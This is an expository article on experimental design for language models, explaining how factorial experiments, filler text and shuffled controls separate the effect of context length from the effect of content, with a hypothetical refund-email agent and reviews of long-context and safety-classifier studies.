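# Separating the effect of a long context from the effect of what it says: factorial experiments on language models

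## Why a longer history is usually also a different history

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants run on language models, as do agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering email or editing code. The model processes text in short pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, 100 tokens are about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, though the count varies between models and languages.

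The context is all the text that a model takes as input when it produces its next output, and its length is measured in tokens. It includes instructions from the company that runs the agent, earlier messages, the model's own replies, documents and the results of tools. The history is the part of the context that came before the current question. It grows automatically, because every reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for the company's newer models as one million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

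A model that has worked through a long history often behaves differently from a fresh one. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour, judgments or stated values over the course of a history, whatever the cause. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *ContextEcho*, a study of long programming sessions. They mean an observable shift in how the assistant answers, relative to matched reference contexts, and do not assume that the model has a lasting self that has changed.

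When a model behaves differently after a long history, the cause might be the amount of text or what the text says. A company that condenses its agent's history into a one-page summary has reduced the amount, but if the content caused the problem, the summary may preserve that content.

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an agent to answer customer email. The shop's refund policy is at the start of the context and leaves borderline requests to the agent's judgment. Over a day, the agent answers 200 hostile emails. It then refuses polite requests for borderline refunds more often than it did in the morning. If each email and each reply is 150 words long, the history holds 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens, which fits easily into a million-token context.

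This agent's context is 80,000 tokens long, while a fresh copy's is only a few hundred. Length may matter by itself, since Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. The agent's history is also hostile, while the fresh copy has read nothing hostile. Finally, the refund policy is now much further back in the context. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, instructions that apply from the start of a conversation go in a separate field ahead of the messages, so the policy comes just before the first email but 80,000 tokens before the 201st.

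That last difference is easy to overlook, and the evidence on it is indirect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarises earlier question-answering experiments in which models did best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of the context, and worse when it was in the middle. The same paper notes that a standing instruction differs from a passage to look up, so those experiments do not show how distance affects a model's adherence to a refund policy, but they are a reason not to assume that it has no effect.

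Nobody arranged for these differences to go together. Each hostile email adds tokens, adds hostility and pushes the policy further back, all at once.

### Histories the agent could have had

Attributing the refusals to one of these differences requires a claim about how the agent would have behaved after a history it did not have. The accumulation effect is the change in behaviour caused by more context when what the context says is held fixed. In the shop example, this is the difference between the agent's behaviour after 200 emails of some kind and its behaviour after ten emails of the same kind. The content effect is the change caused by what the context says when its length is held fixed. Here, the comparison is between 200 hostile emails and 200 neutral ones that take up the same number of tokens.

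Both effects compare the results of different histories that someone could have given the agent. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes, and *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) uses them to define treatment effects. Each experimental unit has one potential outcome for every combination of treatments. The effect of a treatment on that unit is the average outcome over the half of the combinations that include the treatment, minus the average over the half that do not. Here the unit is one refund request put to one agent.

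In most sciences these alternatives cannot be observed. A patient who took the drug, for example, cannot also have gone without it. Language models are far easier to experiment on. A model normally keeps nothing between requests, so the calling program must send the whole history every time, and Anthropic notes that the assistant's earlier turns need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore write any history, put the refund request at the end, record the answer and start again with another history. Ding and colleagues do something close to this with real sessions. They copy a session at a chosen point, ask the copy a question and then discard the copy, and they describe each answer as a counterfactual observation.

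Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same history can lead to a refusal on one run and a refund on the next. The comparison is therefore between refusal rates over many runs.

Comparing the agent with a fresh copy that has an empty history doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Suppose the fresh copy refuses 10% of borderline requests and the agent refuses 75% after 200 hostile emails. Suppose the agent is also tested with a third history, made up of 200 neutral emails about delivery dates and order numbers. If it still refuses 75%, hostility added nothing at that length, and the whole 65-point increase is due to length (or to distance from the policy, which grows with length). If it refuses 10%, length had no effect by itself. The original two results are consistent with either outcome, and repeating that comparison would only measure the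 65-point difference more precisely.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as the change in a model's answer between an empty context and an accumulated one. It reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. This figure shows that the beliefs drifted, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of the discussion's length from the effect of its arguments.

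Ding and colleagues instead compare the real session with meaningless filler that has the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns, so a difference between the two cannot come from length alone. In the shop, this would mean comparing 200 hostile emails with an equally long stretch of something else. This comparison estimates the effect of content at one length, but not the effect of length itself.

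### Four refusal rates

Estimating both effects takes histories that the shop never produced. Call length and content the factors, meaning the things that the experimenter varies. Each factor has two levels: a history is short (ten emails) or long (200 emails), and it is neutral or hostile. Each combination of levels is a cell, and an experiment that tests every combination has a factorial design. The experimenter puts the same borderline requests at the end of all four histories and counts refusals. Say the rates come out like this:

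| | Short history | Long history | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral emails | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Hostile emails | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Effect of hostile content | 40 points | 50 points | |

The figures in the margins are simple effects. A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other, so length has two of them, 15 points among neutral histories and 25 among hostile ones. (*Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) uses the name "conditional main effect" for the same thing.)

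The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. For length:

(15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points.

For content:

(40 + 50) / 2 = 45 points.

The interaction is how much the effect of one factor differs between levels of the other. Lengthening the history adds 25 points when the emails are hostile and 15 when they are neutral, so the interaction is 10 points. The effect of content gives the same result, since hostile emails add 50 points in the long history and 40 in the short one.

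The long hostile cell, at 75%, is 65 points above the short neutral one. Lengthening the history first adds 15 points, and making the emails hostile then adds 50. In the other order, hostility adds 40 points and length then adds 25, so the amount credited to length depends on the order. The main effects average the two orders, giving 20 points for length and 45 for hostility, which add up to 65. So "length accounts for 20 of the 65 points" is a fair summary of the table, though no two cells in it differ by 20 points.

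Factorial designs come from agriculture. Ronald Fisher urged field experimenters to use them in 1926, while he worked at the Rothamsted research station in England, and Yates (1935) used Fisher's name for them in the title *Complex Experiments*. Yates also explained that varying one factor at a time is simpler than testing every combination, but can miss how the effect of one factor depends on another. A researcher who studied length only with neutral emails would report an effect of 15 points and would not know that it is 25 for hostile ones. Testing every combination doesn't waste effort either, since every run is used to compare both lengths and contents.

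Papers differ in how they scale the interaction. Yates halves it, which would give 5 points for this table instead of 10. Halving lets him recover the difference between any two cells by adding and subtracting the main effects and the interaction, and it gives all three the same precision. The unhalved difference is easier to read off the table, and the 2021 paper on regression also defines its conditional interactions without halving.

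Interactions take more runs to measure precisely than main effects do. With 100 independent runs in each cell, each main effect here has a standard error of about 4 points, and the unhalved interaction has one of about 8.5. An interaction of 10 points could therefore easily be noise. The experimenter would need nearly 300 runs per cell for an interaction of that size to be two standard errors from zero.

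### From the table to a cause

We need four premises to conclude from the refusal rates under these four histories that a longer history causes a 20-point increase in refusals and hostile content causes a 45-point increase.

1. The long and short cells differ only in length.
2. The hostile and neutral cells differ only in what they say.
3. The experimenter assigned the history, and the behaviour under measurement did not produce it.
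4. There is a justification for the scale on which the effects are added.

Any of them can fail.

The long and short columns of the refund table differ in more than token count. The long cells put more distance between the request and the policy, and the long hostile cell contains twenty times as many insults as the short one. The added text can also have its own effects. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) measured an apparent drift under long contexts and later traced it to padding that kept repeating the same passage. Varied padding produced no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens, though the test covered a single agent, which Tanner also counts as a contributor to the research. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of methods for psychologists who study language models, warns that providers sometimes update a model without notice, so an experimenter who ran the short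 cells one month and the long cells the next might be comparing two models.

As for content, a hostile email differs from a neutral one in more than its hostility. It uses different words, and it may also include new facts, such as that the product breaks or that customers are threatening to sue. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the edit to the text is exact but the resulting change in meaning is not, because other features of the prompt change along with the intended one. "The effect of hostility" could therefore refer to several different comparisons. The review for psychologists gives a good example from Gui and Toubia, who told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model answered as if the whole market had changed, including past prices and competitors' prices.

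Assignment fails when the histories come from a real log, because the agent wrote half of the text. Suppose length has no effect, but customers who get a refusal write back to argue. Threads with many refusals would then grow long, and a plot of refusals against length would slope upward. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots on stretches of conversation, faces a version of this problem when it varies how many earlier messages the chatbot has in context. It therefore fits an additional statistical model with two explanatory variables, the depth of the context and how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the chatbot's earlier turns.

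The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Adding 20 points to 45 treats a step from 10% to 15% as equal to a step from 50% to 55%, and nothing about refunds justifies that. This concern is as old as the method. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, notes that Fisher tried both a multiplicative and an additive model in 1923. On the log-odds scale, a common choice for rates, the interaction in the refund table is zero.

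## Length, amount and share: three quantities that padding changes together

The first of the four premises is that the long and short cells differ only in length. This fails in the hostile row of the refund table, because the long history also contains twenty times as much hostility. The experimenter could instead keep ten hostile emails in both histories and add 190 neutral emails to the long one. The amount of hostility would then be equal, but hostile emails would make up all of the short history and only a twentieth of the long one.

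Call the length of the context L and the amount of key material k, both in tokens. Key material is the part of the history whose influence the experimenter is studying, here the hostile emails. The share s is the fraction of the context that is key material:

s = k / L

Any two of length, amount and share determine the third, so an experimenter who changes the length cannot hold both the amount and the share constant. For example, 500 tokens of key material make up 25% of a 2,000-token context. If the experimenter pads the context to 20,000 tokens, the same 500 tokens make up only 2.5% of it. Keeping the share at 25% would require 5,000 tokens of key material.

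The problem disappears only when there is no key material, because amount and share are then zero at every length. The neutral row of the refund table has no key material, so the 15-point effect of length there is free of this problem. The problem does affect the 25-point effect in the hostile row and the 20-point main effect, which averages the two rows.

### What a regression can't recover, and what a grid can

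It is tempting to record all three quantities for every run and let a regression sort out which one matters. Taking logarithms shows why this fails:

log s = log k − log L

A model that gives each quantity its own log-linear effect,

refusal rate = a + b log L + c log k + d log s,

is therefore the same model as

refusal rate = a + (b − d) log L + (c + d) log k.

The data can determine b − d and c + d, but not b, c and d. Suppose that refusals fall by 10 points whenever the experimenter pads a history to ten times its length, and rise by 10 points with ten times as much hostile text in a history of fixed length. Perhaps only share matters, at 10 points for each tenfold change. Or perhaps length lowers refusals by 10 points, amount raises them by 10, and share does nothing. Both accounts predict the same refusal rate for every history that anyone could write, so more runs won't help. (Demographers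 have the same trouble with age, calendar year and year of birth.)

Statistical software usually drops one of the three quantities and reports coefficients for the other two. If it drops amount, the coefficient on length is the effect of a longer context at a constant share, so the longer context also contains more key material.

A full grid over k and L is more useful. Each cell below gives the share that results:

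| | L = 2,000 | L = 20,000 | L = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 50 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| k = 500 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| k = 5,000 | impossible | 25% | 2.5% |

Moving right along a row adds padding, moving down a column adds key material at a fixed length, and moving diagonally lengthens the context while keeping the share of key material fixed. If behaviour depends only on share, it should be the same in the three cells at 2.5%. If it depends only on amount, it should be the same across each row. Either prediction can turn out false, so a grid can refute the claim that one quantity is enough to predict behaviour. But it can't show how much of a log-linear trend is due to each of the three quantities.

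An experiment at a single context length can't separate amount from share. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between the density of distracting passages and performance at a fixed length, where density and amount rise in exact proportion. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) also varied the proportion of misleading passages at a fixed length, but did so at several lengths. In one of their tests at 128,000 tokens, 58% of the total loss of accuracy came with the first 10% of misleading passages. They found the same early drop at other lengths, but this is weaker evidence for share than it looks, because 10% of a 128,000-token context is already about 100 passages of the size they used. If the damage levels off after the first few passages, whatever the length, the curves would look much the same.

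Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, came closer to a grid. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash maths questions with a short or long version of the relevant text, placed among roughly 25,000, 50,000 or 75,000 tokens of unrelated solutions. The model answered better with the long version at every context length. The long version could run to 5,000 tokens, while the short version was only the final answer, so the short version made up a smaller share of even the shortest contexts than the long version did of the longest. As a result, no two conditions had different amounts of relevant text but the same share. The versions also differed in content, because only the long one included a worked solution. Bianchi and colleagues concede that size and share may be confounded.

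### Padding as a test of length

Many experiments on length stay within one row of the grid. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took up to 256 tokens of text containing the answer to a question and put unrelated passages in front of it until the context reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require facts from several passages, and from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with the answer in a single place. The padding also reduced the evidence from the whole context to an eighth of it, although Dhara and Sheth describe the experiment as isolating the effect of context length because the evidence stays the same.

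A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to one. As a simple null model, Dhara and Sheth assume that the evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens. Under this model, a longer context does harm only by lowering that share.

The same ambiguity affects experiments that shorten a context. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering out passages helps mainly by reducing length, and that removing misleading passages helps much less until almost none are left. But a filter that keeps the correct passage also raises that passage's share of the context.

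Because adding competing passages increases both the competition and the total context, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the number of passages at 20 and varied their content. Given only the correct passage, Phi-2, a small model, gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time. Adding 19 strong competitors reduced this to 24.5%, and replacing 15 of those with weaker ones raised it to 30.5%. The 6-point recovery is an effect of content. The remaining 22-point gap from the single-passage result combines the effects of the greater length, the correct passage's smaller share of the context and the four strong competitors that remained.

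### Fifteen safety classifiers

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to separate share from length by lengthening contexts in two ways. They tested 15 safety classifiers, models that label a prompt or a reply safe or unsafe. Two of the models count twice, once in a strict setting and once in a loose one. The main measure was unsafe recall, the percentage of unsafe items that a classifier labels unsafe. Context lengths ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step.

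In the padded set, each context contained one short passage, surrounded by Wikipedia text. Chen and colleagues had first removed any piece of Wikipedia text that one of their screening classifiers flagged as unsafe. In the repeated set, copies of one unsafe passage filled the whole context, so the share of unsafe text was always 100%. These are the average recall figures:

| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
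|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in neutral text | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
| The unsafe passage repeated | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

Both sets became 128 times as long, but recall fell almost three times as far in the padded set. Chen and colleagues attribute the 17.91-point fall in the other set to absolute length, and the additional fall in the padded set to dilution, the shrinking share of unsafe text. They conclude that dilution is the main cause.

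The study also sorted the padded contexts by share. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the context and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. But sorting by share is largely sorting by length, since a 150-word passage makes up at least half of the context only at 256 words, and less than 0.5% only at 32,768 words. Because the unsafe passages differ in length, the data could be arranged in a grid of passage length by context length. However, the passages come from 17 benchmarks, with average prompt lengths from about 8 words to more than 180, so comparing short passages with long ones would partly compare different benchmarks.

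Chen and colleagues also tested six of the classifiers with parts of the padded contexts hidden from the model's attention. Recall was 47.8% with everything visible. It rose to 70.2% when only the unsafe passage was visible, and fell to 24.0% when only an equal amount of filler was visible. They infer that the recovery came from preserving the unsafe passage, not from shortening the input.

The comparison with filler shows that cutting text at random doesn't help, which is unsurprising because it leaves almost nothing unsafe to detect. But showing only the unsafe passage raises its share and reduces how much text the classifier can attend to. Because this reverses both changes that padding made, it can't show which one lowered recall. The recovery in recall does count against an effect of total input length alone, because the other text was hidden from attention but remained in the input.

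### Another account of the same figures

Repeating the passage keeps its share of the context fixed but increases its amount. A 100-word passage appears once in 100 words of context and more than 300 times in 32,768 words. The 17.91-point fall is therefore the combined effect of more length and more unsafe text. If extra copies make it easier for a classifier to detect the unsafe text, the fall understates the harm from length alone.

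The two changes in recall fit very different accounts. The table below gives the effect on recall, in points, of multiplying each quantity by 128:

| | Length | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount has no effect | −17.91 | 0 | +33.03 |
| Share has no effect | −50.94 | +33.03 | 0 |

Padding multiplies length by 128 and divides share by 128, so the first account predicts a change of −17.91 − 33.03 = −50.94 points in the padded set. The second account predicts the same change from length alone. Repetition multiplies both length and amount, so the second account predicts a change of −50.94 + 33.03 = −17.91 points, the same as the first. Any account between these two also fits. Chen and colleagues' attribution is the first account, which assumes that the amount of unsafe text makes no difference once its share is fixed.

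That assumption has something in its favour. The three-hundredth copy of a passage tells a classifier nothing that the first did not, so the amount of information arguably stays constant. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, made this argument for an earlier version of the design. They filled contexts of up to 3,000 tokens with copies of the two paragraphs needed to answer a true-or-false question. They expected no loss of accuracy, but it fell with length in all five of the models that they tested. If extra copies do nothing, that is an effect of length. If they help, length did even more harm than the scores show. (Text that repeats itself hundreds of times is also an unusual thing to give a model.)

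Chen and colleagues describe their residual inconsistently. When they discuss how dilution works, they describe the repeated set as a null, with no dilution and no drop in recall, although average recall fell by 17.91 points. That discussion covers six classifiers and the average covers all 15, so "null" may fit the six better, but it does not fit the overall result.

Some evidence also suggests that length causes errors that dilution can't explain. WildGuard-7B's recall on safe items, which contain no unsafe text to dilute, fell from 83.75% to 56.94% in the padded set. At the greatest length, nearly 40% of its outputs were not valid labels, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. Most of the classifiers produced few or no invalid outputs, so this problem is limited to particular models, but it still affects an average over 15 of them.

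The best evidence for dilution comes from inside the models. Following the way Gao and colleagues model attention, suppose that all key tokens get the same attention score and all filler tokens score lower by a margin m. The fraction of attention on the key material is then

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−m)).

Length enters this formula only through the share. With a margin of zero, the fraction of attention equals the share, which is Dhara and Sheth's null model. With a margin of 5, cutting the share from 25% to 2.5% lowers the fraction of attention only from 98% to 79%.

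Chen and colleagues found that attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 across six classifiers in the padded set. Padding a passage from 256 words to 32,768 divides its share of the text by 128, so the classifiers discounted much of the filler, but not all. In the repeated set, attention on the unsafe text rose with length. This supports dilution as the cause of much of the fall in the padded set, but leaves the fall in the repeated set unexplained.

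But a low share of tokens doesn't always hurt performance. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid one short sentence containing a code number in up to 32,768 tokens of neutral text. At that length, the sentence was less than 0.1% of the context, yet a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still gave the right number at least 96% of the time. Finding a code number is easier than judging whether a long text is unsafe, so this doesn't overturn the result for the classifiers. It does show that we can't tell whether a low share will hurt performance without knowing the task and the filler.

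Liu's experiment also suggests that amount can matter when share is constant. In another condition, statements in the same format as the correct one filled the context, and some gave a different code for the same item. The density of these contradictions stayed roughly constant, with an average of 3.2 in 2,048 tokens and 50.5 in 32,768. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 2.82 at about 8,000 tokens and by 4.76 at about 32,000. Neutral text of the same lengths barely lowered it, so the growing number of contradictions is the likelier cause, although length might matter only when contradictions are present. The key material here, the contradictions, does harm, whereas in the repeated set it helps detection, but in both cases it looks unsafe to assume that amount is irrelevant at a fixed share.

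### Which quantity "accumulation" should name

Measuring an accumulation effect requires holding fixed what the context says. That could mean fixing either the amount of key material or its share of the context, depending on the research question.

If the shop's owner wants to know how another day of similar email will affect the agent, the experiment should compare ten emails with 200 and keep the share of hostile emails fixed. The agent's history will get longer and contain more hostile emails at the same time, so an experiment that separated the two wouldn't match the shop's conditions. "Accumulation" here means a growing amount of the same material, and the result shouldn't be reported as an effect of length alone.

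The owner might instead ask whether one abusive email from the morning still affects the agent in the evening, after a day of ordinary messages. To test this, the amount of abuse should stay fixed while the context grows. Accumulation in this sense means added length, and it includes dilution, because the email's share of the context has to fall. The single copy of the refund policy is diluted too, even on the hostile day. Each new email makes it a smaller part of the context, while hostile emails remain nearly all of the rest.

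Someone who claims that a model gets worse with long inputs, whatever they contain, is using "accumulation" to mean length alone. Supporting that claim requires histories without any key material, such as the neutral row of the refund table, where neither amount nor share can change. A fall in the padded or repeated set isn't enough. Every experiment should report k and L for each cell, so that readers can work out the share and see which of the three quantities changed.

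## Whether any filler text is neutral

Even a long history without hostile emails needs filler, which is text that the experimenter adds to lengthen the context without otherwise influencing the model. If the filler does influence the model in some other way, the experimenter will mistake that influence for an effect of length.

Neutral filler would have to meet three requirements:

- It has no bearing on the test question. An email about a late parcel breaks this requirement if the agent replies by refunding the postage, because that reply is a precedent for the next refund.
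- It contains no pattern for the model to continue. Two hundred delivery questions, each answered with a cheerful yes, may never mention refunds, but an agent that has written yes 200 times may well write it again. (Factual questions as filler in a judging task carry the same risk, and so does a single repeated token in place of an agent's history.)
- It makes no demand on the model's attention.

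Visible filler can't fully meet the attention requirement, because every token the model can attend to takes some attention from the others. At best, an experimenter can choose filler that takes attention only because of its length, not because it resembles the question or stands out.

Even the requirement that filler have no bearing on the task is easy to break. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems per condition. Kimi k2.5 solved 98% of the test problems when the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, but only 40% when the filler was the same kind of problem without solutions. For GLM-5.1 the figures were 98% and 64%. Both fillers were the same length, so length can't explain these differences. The models were often solving the filler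 problems instead of the test problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the right answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the test problem came last.

### Essays, blank space and hidden text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long input harms performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The four tasks were adding three variables from a list of 50, school maths, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and short programming exercises. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with every kind of filler. For three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude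 model, they report results on these tasks only with blank space as the filler.

To test retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the open models, in separate runs, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same as with no filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. At most 3 points of that 24-point fall can come from problems it couldn't recite.

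In other checks, Mistral's recitation score fell by 28.9 points on the multiple-choice problems and Llama's fell by 17 on the lists of variables, so the "perfect retrieval" in the title applies only to the best cases. Reciting a passage on request also doesn't prove that the model used it when solving the problem.

The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler:

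| | Essays | Blank space | Hidden filler | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, maths | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, coding | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, maths | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
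| Mistral, coding | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Du and colleagues summarise the drops in accuracy as 13.9% to 85%. The 85% figure is Llama's drop on the sums with essays, from 96% to 11%. The 13.9% figure matches Mistral's drop on multiple choice with only 7,500 tokens of essays. Several drops in the table are smaller, so the range doesn't cover everything they measured.

The essays, by Paul Graham, are unrelated to the sums and programming exercises and don't loop, but they are coherent prose and may draw a good deal of attention. Blank space is also irrelevant to the tasks and probably draws less attention, but it is about the most repetitive text possible, so it breaks the requirement about patterns. On the sums, Llama's score fell 37 points more with essays than with the same amount of blank space in the same place, and that difference must come from the filler.

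Hidden filler appears to meet all three requirements. A mask prevents the model from attending to it, so it can't compete with the evidence, supply a pattern or take any attention. It affects only the position numbers, which still include the hidden tokens, so the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence with nothing visible in between.

Hidden filler harmed Llama more than blank space did on every task, and more than the essays did on the maths and coding tasks. If it were neutral, it should have done less harm than the other kinds. Liu found a clearer case of the same problem in the code-number task. With about 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always gave the right number, whether the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With the same fillers hidden, it was right only 48% to 54% of the time. Liu attributes the loss from hiding the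 filler to the long gap this leaves in the position numbering, which never occurs in training.

Liu also repeated the hidden-filler test on MMLU with two other models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. So Du and colleagues' result replicates, but it may not measure the loss caused by length.

Blank space is suspect too. On the same benchmark, with about 4,000 tokens of filler, Liu reports these scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

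| No filler | Visible neutral text | Hidden filler | Blank space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.1% | 57.5% | 53.9% | 36.0% |

The two fillers that look emptiest reduced performance the most. This result comes from one small model at one length. Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond that length, so it might also reduce performance severely at 30,000 tokens.

Filler between the evidence and the question also pushes them apart. Du and colleagues therefore tried putting the blank space before the evidence, so that the question came straight after the evidence. In the last column of their results, the losses are smaller than with the blank space in between in seven of the eight rows, but all eight rows still show a loss, so distance can't be the whole cause.

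Length could thus do harm in two ways: by taking attention away from the evidence, or by putting distance between the evidence and the question. Hiding the filler removes only the competition for attention, while moving blank space to the front removes only the distance. No condition removes both, and such a condition would be pointless for Llama and Mistral. Their attention depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their positions in the context, so hidden filler ahead of all the evidence would leave the calculation practically unchanged. In these models, an effect of "length alone" must come from attention to the filler or from distance.

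Blank space mostly lowered the commercial models' scores less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini lost nothing on the sums and at most 7 points on any other task, and Gemini's maths score rose by 6.2 points. Claude's multiple-choice score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so at least part of this fall probably comes from answers in the wrong format. Claude's published figures for sums and coding are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

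Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's maths score with no filler varies from 64.2% to 70.6% across their results, so differences of a few points mean little. The models are also about two years old, and the losses may not be the same size in current models.

They also tested a remedy, in which Mistral recited the evidence and then solved the maths problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could therefore still do the maths, but the new prompt removed the essays, the distance and the length at once, so the recovery doesn't show which of them had lowered its accuracy.

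### Wrong answers and changed values

All of these tasks have right answers, so the losses reflect reduced ability. The shop's owner wants to know whether the agent has become harsher about borderline refunds, which have no single right answer, but reduced ability can look like harshness.

Suppose that after a long neutral history the agent loses track of the refund policy in 37.5% of cases and in effect tosses a coin. In the other cases it refuses 10% of borderline requests, as it did before. Its refusal rate is then

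0.625 × 10% + 0.375 × 50% = 25%.

This equals the rate in the long neutral cell of the refund table. Refusals rose by 15 points, although the agent grants refunds no less often when it applies the policy.

The experimenter can check for this by adding weaker requests, which the agent refuses 90% of the time after a short history. Coin-tossing would reduce refusals of these:

0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%.

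A harsher agent would refuse at least as many as before. The check isn't perfect, because an agent that loses track of the policy might refuse by default instead of choosing at random, which would raise both rates. But an experiment that counts only refusals of borderline requests can't separate the two explanations. The losses that Du and colleagues found are a good reason to include the check, but they don't by themselves show that a long history changes what a model favours.

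### A persona that seemed to shrink

The apparent drift that Tanner traced to repeated padding was in an agent's persona, which is closer to values. The agent, Ada, runs on a Claude Sonnet model with a 4,200-token description of its character and values. At each context length, Tanner gave Ada three prompts, 50 times each: a challenge to prove that it had an identity, a request for a status update, and a question about what persists between its sessions.

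The analysis compares the first ten tokens of the answers. The distance between two questions is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if both questions get the same openings equally often, and reaches its maximum of √(ln 2), about 0.833, if they have no opening in common. A quantity called magnitude combines the three distances into one number. If all three distances equal d, the magnitude is

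3 / (1 + 2e^(−d)).

This gives 1 when the openings are the same for all three questions and 1.6044 at the maximum distance.

With about 4,000 tokens of context, Ada's answers had the maximum magnitude. The magnitude fell to 1.5875 at about 143,000 tokens and 1.5888 at about 259,000. Both falls are small, but both 95% confidence intervals lie entirely below the starting value. The same model without the description showed no change at any length. The long context seemed to be reducing the magnitude of the persona's answers.

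The filler was dull bureaucratic text. Tanner checked that it did not affect answer quality in a short context, then repeated the same block to fill the long contexts. With varied bureaucratic text, every distance stayed at its maximum through 150,000 tokens. So the original filler probably had no bearing on the questions, but repeating it gave the model a pattern. The short-context check could not have caught this, because the problem only arises once the text repeats.

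Tanner attributes both falls to the repetition but did not test varied filler beyond 150,000 tokens, so the fall at 259,000 tokens has no matching comparison.

The measure is also insensitive, because the three questions are so different that the model scores the maximum even without a persona. If Ada had lost its persona completely and answered like the bare model, the magnitude would not have changed, so "no measurable change" is weak evidence that the persona survived.

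Another of Tanner's measurements is more useful here. In a short context, Ada began its answers to two of the questions with "I" every time, while the bare model began with "This". At about 155,000 tokens of looped filler, Ada also began with "This". Tanner has not repeated this test with varied filler, so the change in the persona's opening could be due to length, looping or both.

All of this comes from one agent, and Tanner graded the quality of its answers himself, giving five out of five in every condition. The contraction was measured from counts of opening tokens, so it doesn't depend on those grades.

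The artefact matters for other experiments that fill a context with copies of a passage. For example, looping could have caused part of the drop in the safety classifiers' recall on the repeated set. But repetition doesn't always hurt performance, since a single repeated sentence was one of the visible fillers that barely affected results on Liu's code-number task.

### Shuffled text as a control

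An experimenter can also shuffle the history to make a control. This keeps the words and the length but destroys the order and much of the text's meaning.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used this control to measure how much the order of earlier words helps to predict later ones. The study takes a 30-token passage from the middle of a document and gives a language model the preceding 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens, once in their real order and once scrambled. The outcome is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the passage better. For each added stretch of context, the benefit of order is

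(fall in perplexity per added token, real order) − (fall in perplexity per added token, scrambled).

Barenholtz found that perplexity falls along a regular curve as the context grows even when the text is just random tokens, so the results would be misleading without the subtraction. The subtraction removes almost all of that curve. In ten collections of real writing and speech, a benefit remained after the subtraction, and it shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance.

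A shuffle destroys more when the pieces are smaller. Shuffling whole sentences leaves each sentence readable, while scrambling tokens leaves only the vocabulary. Barenholtz found that the order of the sentences made little difference beyond about 100 tokens, but their content still helped at longer distances. Shuffling the shop's hostile emails by sentence would leave most of the insults intact, while scrambling them by token would break up the insults but keep the abusive words.

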